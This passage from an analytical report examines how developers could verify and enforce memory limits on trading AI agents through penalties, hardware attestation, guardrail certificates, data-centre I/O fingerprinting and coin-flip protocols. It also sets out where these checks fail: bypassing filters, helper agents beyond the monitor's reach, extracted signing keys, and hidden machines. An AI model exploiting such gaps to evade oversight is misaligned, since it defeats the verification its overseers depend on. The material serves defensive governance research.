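Each developer now does better by dropping the limit whatever the other does, although both would rather both keep it than both drop it. In general, this happens when the benefit of cooperation is greater than the lost usefulness, but smaller than the lost usefulness plus what an unlimited agent can take. If the unlimited agent could take only 5 points, a developer would have no reason to drop the limit as long as the other kept it. If the lost usefulness were greater than the benefit, neither would want the limit, as with the lost joint value in Liang and Xu's bargaining trials.

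A penalty can make mutual restraint an equilibrium. In the second table, a developer that drops the limit while the other keeps it gains 3 points, so an expected penalty of 3 is enough. If inspectors catch one violation in five, the fine has to be 15. The expected penalty has to be 13, and the fine 65, to make keeping the limit the better choice even when the other developer has dropped it.

Observation can replace the fine if the developers keep dealing with each other. Suppose that each month there is a 90% chance of another month of business, and that each developer drops its limit for good once it discovers that the other has done so. Keeping the limit earns an expected 60 points. Dropping it secretly earns about 59 if the other developer finds out after ten months and 62 if it takes eleven, so the limits hold only if each developer can detect a violation within ten months. But capping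 the agents only shifts the problem of cooperation to the developers, who have no computational limits themselves and cooperate here because their relationship has no known end.

Checking before dealings begin would help more. If each agent refuses to deal on limited terms until it has proof that the other is limited, a developer can't gain 9 points by being the only one to drop the limit. The choice is then between 6 points if both agents are limited and 0 if neither is.

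*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the same worry among states, which may refuse to limit their AI development if they can't trust others to limit theirs. Whoever can check a limit and punish violations should also consider punishing the harmful behaviour directly. For example, if an agent's defections are easier to observe than its memory, the agent could be fined for defecting, which would leave its abilities intact.

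### What a certificate can establish about an agent

Proof that an agent is limited would probably rely on remote attestation. A protected part of a computer computes a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the loaded software and signs the hash with a key that the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Someone elsewhere can then compare the hash with that of the approved software.

Sokolov (2026) explains in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* that an agent's own log is not enough, because a signature proves only that whoever held the key wrote the log, and a modified agent could hold the same key. Sokolov proposes tying each logged result to a signed report on the machine's state and to a fresh random number. In a small test, this check detected a changed model fingerprint, a reused report and a forged result. The test used a simulated security chip and a placeholder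 instead of a real model's fingerprint, so it shows that the procedure works but not that existing hardware is secure.

Omega goes further by certifying the model, the agent's code, its inputs and the policy that governed them. Certifying the platform took 8.3 seconds and certifying the model took 15.6 seconds, but the system can reuse those results. Each new input and output added about 0.2 seconds. The prototype left out part of the planned isolation between agents and the platform.

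*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that would suit a memory limit well. A developer puts a private agent inside a public program that handles all its inputs and outputs, and the hardware certifies that this program ran. Jin and colleagues used the public program as a safety filter. To limit memory, the program could instead build each input from the last m rounds, remove dates and round numbers, and discard everything else. Other owners could check the rule without seeing the agent's private instructions.

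In their tests, the certificate exposed every simulated attempt to alter the filter, the response or the certificate itself. The protected version took 25% to 38% longer at each step and ran on a server that cost about 18 times as much per hour. Jin and colleagues warn that proving a filter ran does not prove safety, since one of their filters caught only 54% of unsafe content. A program that deletes old rounds has a much simpler job and should be easier to get right, but it would still have to prevent the private agent from running commands that bypass it. The agents in the tests also used a model on another company's servers, and the certificate can't show what data those servers keep.

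Current proposals leave larger gaps when an agent uses helper agents. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a system that compares an agent's model, tools and instructions with approved versions before it runs. In the simulation, this check happens once, when a request enters the network, and doesn't cover agents that the request reaches later. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes certifying whether an agent's actions fit its authorised job and looking for patterns across agents on the same cluster. That could reveal some cooperation between an agent and its helpers, but only where the monitor has access to both.

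Knowing which software an agent runs also doesn't establish what the agent can do. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) argues that governance requires attesting an agent's capabilities as well as its hardware. A certificate might prove that an agent saw only its last two rounds, but it takes behavioural tests to check whether the agent can infer which round it is in from a price or a delivery date.

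All these certificates depend on the hardware. Sokolov notes that attestation shifts trust to the chip's manufacturer and to whoever checks the reports. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks, which matter here because the person who wants to break the limit may own the machine. Researchers have extracted signing keys from current server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and then passed graphics-chip checks for work running outside the protected area.

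### Checking whole data centres

A certificate for one agent can't rule out a second agent on another machine. Research on verifying computing use addresses hidden work, but on a very different scale. Baker and colleagues consider rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They describe six largely independent ways to check compliance: security features in the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure power and other physical signals, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence gathering. They expect that determined states could evade the technical methods until research makes substantial progress.

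*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one such method, compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work. If the register is correct and accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a large secret project. The inspectors need a computing facility that both sides trust, which, according to the report, would be hard to provide. The method couldn't detect an agent that secretly counts to 100, because counting takes almost no chip time.

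Records of an agent's inputs would be more useful. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The operator stores the original data, and an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check it. If the operator has misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 random records has a 96% chance of revealing it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

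If an agent's host sends the past rounds with every request, these records would show how many rounds each request contained. If one request in 100 exceeded the limit, about 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding a violation. The design doesn't cover hidden computers elsewhere, and it catches violations only after they happen, so it would have to be combined with a penalty.

A random end date needs far less checking. Cankaya and colleagues' device uses a coin-flip protocol, which lets two parties who distrust each other produce a random number that neither controls. Two owners could run this protocol after every round. Each would secretly choose a number from 0 to 99 and commit to it cryptographically, then both would reveal their numbers and end the dealings if the sum was a multiple of 100. As long as at least one of them chose at random, the chance of ending would be 1%,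 and neither could know the last round in advance. Each owner would have to check only that the other's number matched its commitment, without inspecting the other's agent, memory or hardware.
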